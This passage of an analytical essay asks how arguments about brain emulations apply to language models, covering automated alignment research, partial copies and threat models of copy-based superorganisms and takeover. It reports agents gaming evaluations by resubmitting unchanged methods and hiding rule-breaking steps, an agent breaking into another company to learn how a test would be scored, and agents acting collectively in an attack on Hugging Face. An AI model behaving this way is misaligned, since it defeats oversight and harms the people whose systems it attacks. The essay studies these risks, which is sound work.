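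The agents found improvements for all ten problems. On tests they had never seen, their top-ranked methods beat the untrained models every time, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, whereas the researchers received $150.

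The contest favored the agents. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. Each of the agents' results was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

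On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 percent, but the human figure is the average of six people's methods, according to Anthropic's summary. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

Another experiment comes closer to what Eth had in mind, because the helper was weaker than the model it was helping to align. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks, when one would most expect it to wear off.

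### The work that is hard to check

Researchers already had tests they trusted for all of these problems, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the hardest parts of safety research lack such tests. Developers can't release a very capable AI to see whether it causes a disaster, so someone has to judge what many pieces of indirect evidence imply together. People are bad at this, and they have no safe way to learn from being wrong. Training an AI on their approval would teach it to make the mistakes they are least likely to catch.

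Combining evidence from several reviewers is also difficult, because their mistakes may not be independent. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5 percent chance that they share a blind spot that hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5 percent, however many there are. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they probably share blind spots.

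A thousand copies of one uploaded scientist would have the same weakness. Eth suggested uploading people from diverse cultures, which would help. Developers can use models from different companies, but those models may still have learned from much the same text. A clearer advantage of emulations is that people could recognize the kinds of mistakes emulations make.

The August study also gives some evidence about trust. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a step that broke the rules. A human laboratory might have a similar rate. But the monitor looked for cheating partly in the agents' reasoning, and Anthropic cautions that this may not work as well for future models, with Astra as an example of why.

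Language models therefore already provide some of the help Eth hoped for, on problems with good tests. No one has yet shown that people can rely on them for the judgments needed to decide whether to deploy a dangerous system. Base models could help much less, because they don't reliably follow instructions or carry out long projects.

### Are partial copies the worst case?

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, calls brain-inspired (neuromorphic) AI an undesirable route because engineers could make it work without fully understanding it. He also expected early emulations to produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before the technology became accurate enough to preserve a whole personality.

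Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to a human brain. Safety first falls as a design becomes more brainlike, because the system gets messier and it becomes harder to give it the values one wants. Safety then rises steeply near the end of the curve, where the copy is good enough to include compassion. Neuromorphic AI is at the lowest point. The curve is a sketch that isn't based on data, and its shape depends on the useful parts of a mind being easier to copy than the decent parts.

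Some critics of emulation research think it can't avoid the dip. They expect researchers to reproduce pieces of the brain long before they can reproduce all of it, and AI companies to take whatever pieces make their systems more capable. Using machine learning to fill in the missing pieces makes this worse, since it is easier to find something that works than to find what the brain does. Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg are more optimistic. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they concluded that emulation research may not help AI much, because it depends more on reproducing the brain's algorithms than on understanding them.

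Language models resemble the partial emulations that critics fear in several ways. Developers made them work without understanding them, and their likeness to people is uneven. Companies have also trained these incomplete copies further to make them more useful, with no guarantee that they stay humane, which is what the critics fear would happen to partial emulations. "Distorted human-ish mind" fairly describes an agent that talks about sacrifice and the collective while breaking into another company to learn how a test will be scored.

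The concern about neuromorphic systems is that they might copy the brain's methods of learning and planning but leave out the circuits that make people care about one another. Human text doesn't separate abilities from values so neatly. A network that learns to write like people learns their arguments about fairness along with their recipes and computer programs. Eth thought that explaining values such as fairness or happiness to a machine would be a "Herculean task", but models have learned what people mean by those words quite easily. The ten problems in the August study also responded to a few thousand training examples or fewer in at least one large model, which one wouldn't expect if the system were too messy to align.

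Eth's curve also requires similarity to a brain to be a single quantity. A language model reproduces much of a person's observable behavior but almost none of a brain's structure, so it has no obvious place on the curve.

Bostrom's complaint about poor understanding applies to every large language model, but his claim that partial copies are the worst case doesn't follow for a base model, which has little tendency to pursue anything beyond completing the document it is given. The claim fits better after heavy reinforcement learning, when the model has acquired persistent aims and the abilities to pursue them. Even then, the model would be the worst case only if it were more dangerous than AI that learned entirely by trial and error, and it is hard to believe that a system with no exposure to human values would be safer.

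### What copying and speed are enough to do

Some of the dangers that writers foresaw for emulations could come from any capable software worker, whether or not it works internally like a human mind.

Shulman first argued that an employer could save an emulation at its most alert moment, start a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterward, so that every job got a worker at its best. Most people would object to being deleted, but some wouldn't, because they considered another copy to be themselves or cared more about a cause. Groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, which Shulman called superorganisms, would outcompete everyone else.

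Such groups would be good at cooperating and hard to deter. Shulman imagined a war in which attacking first would destroy the enemy but kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and replace its members from saved copies. A government could also staff its entire army and police force with copies of one loyal individual and regularly reset them to their saved state, so that none changed its mind. Shulman noted that the same methods could protect a permanent dictatorship, but could also protect a liberal constitution or enforce a treaty.

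Companies already use language models much as Shulman described. Each conversation starts from the same saved weights, and the session normally ends when the job is done. Companies didn't have to find a model with unusual views about personal identity to do this. Models are also far cheaper to copy than emulations would be, so this danger applies to them sooner and more strongly. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents gave up their own chances to benefit the group. A summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that, in experiments, teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

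Shulman assumed that all copies in a superorganism would share stable motives. Copies of a language model start with the same weights, but their behavior depends heavily on what they read, and some agents in the July incident refused to join in. This difference is mildly reassuring, though reinforcement learning with a shared reward could reduce the variation between copies.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived early, while chips are slow, because its effects would be more gradual. It would also be much safer if nobody could easily steal computing time, because a copy that can seize other people's machines can multiply without paying for them, and no one can limit its numbers. They tentatively favor developing the technology in the open, as long as the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If they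 can't, openness may make things worse.

Neither condition looks favorable for language models. They became capable when huge data centers already existed, so there was plenty of fast hardware to run them. And while most emulations of ordinary people would be bad at hacking, OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. The company has responded with stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model and monitoring of everything it does internally. Eckersley and Sandberg treated computer security as a condition of the world that emulations would enter. Copies of a language model can change that condition themselves, by attacking systems or by finding and repairing flaws first.

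The table includes the claim about inherited motives for comparison.

| Claim about emulations | Premise it needs | Base models | Heavily RL-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They inherit human motives | Copying carries over what makes people act decently | Partly: many human characters, good and bad | Weaker: rewards can outweigh what the model inherited |
| People understand how they perform | Abilities and habits go together as in a person | Weakly: performance depends on the character in the text | Mostly no: uneven abilities, and reasoning that is getting harder to monitor |
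| Progress past human level is slow | An opaque copy improves mainly with hardware | Partly: gains depend on computing and text | No: abilities have risen fast, though research pace has not yet doubled at Anthropic |
| They help with later, stranger AI | The helpers are fast, well-meaning and reliable | Little: they can't carry out long projects dependably | Partly: yes where good tests exist, unproven where judgment matters |
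| Partial copies are the worst case | Useful abilities get copied before human values | Doubtful: text carries both, and the model pursues little | Plausible: added aims on a poorly understood base |
| Copies can act as one group or take over computers | Cheap copying, speed and enough skill | Copying yes, skill mostly no | Yes: this danger needs no resemblance to people |
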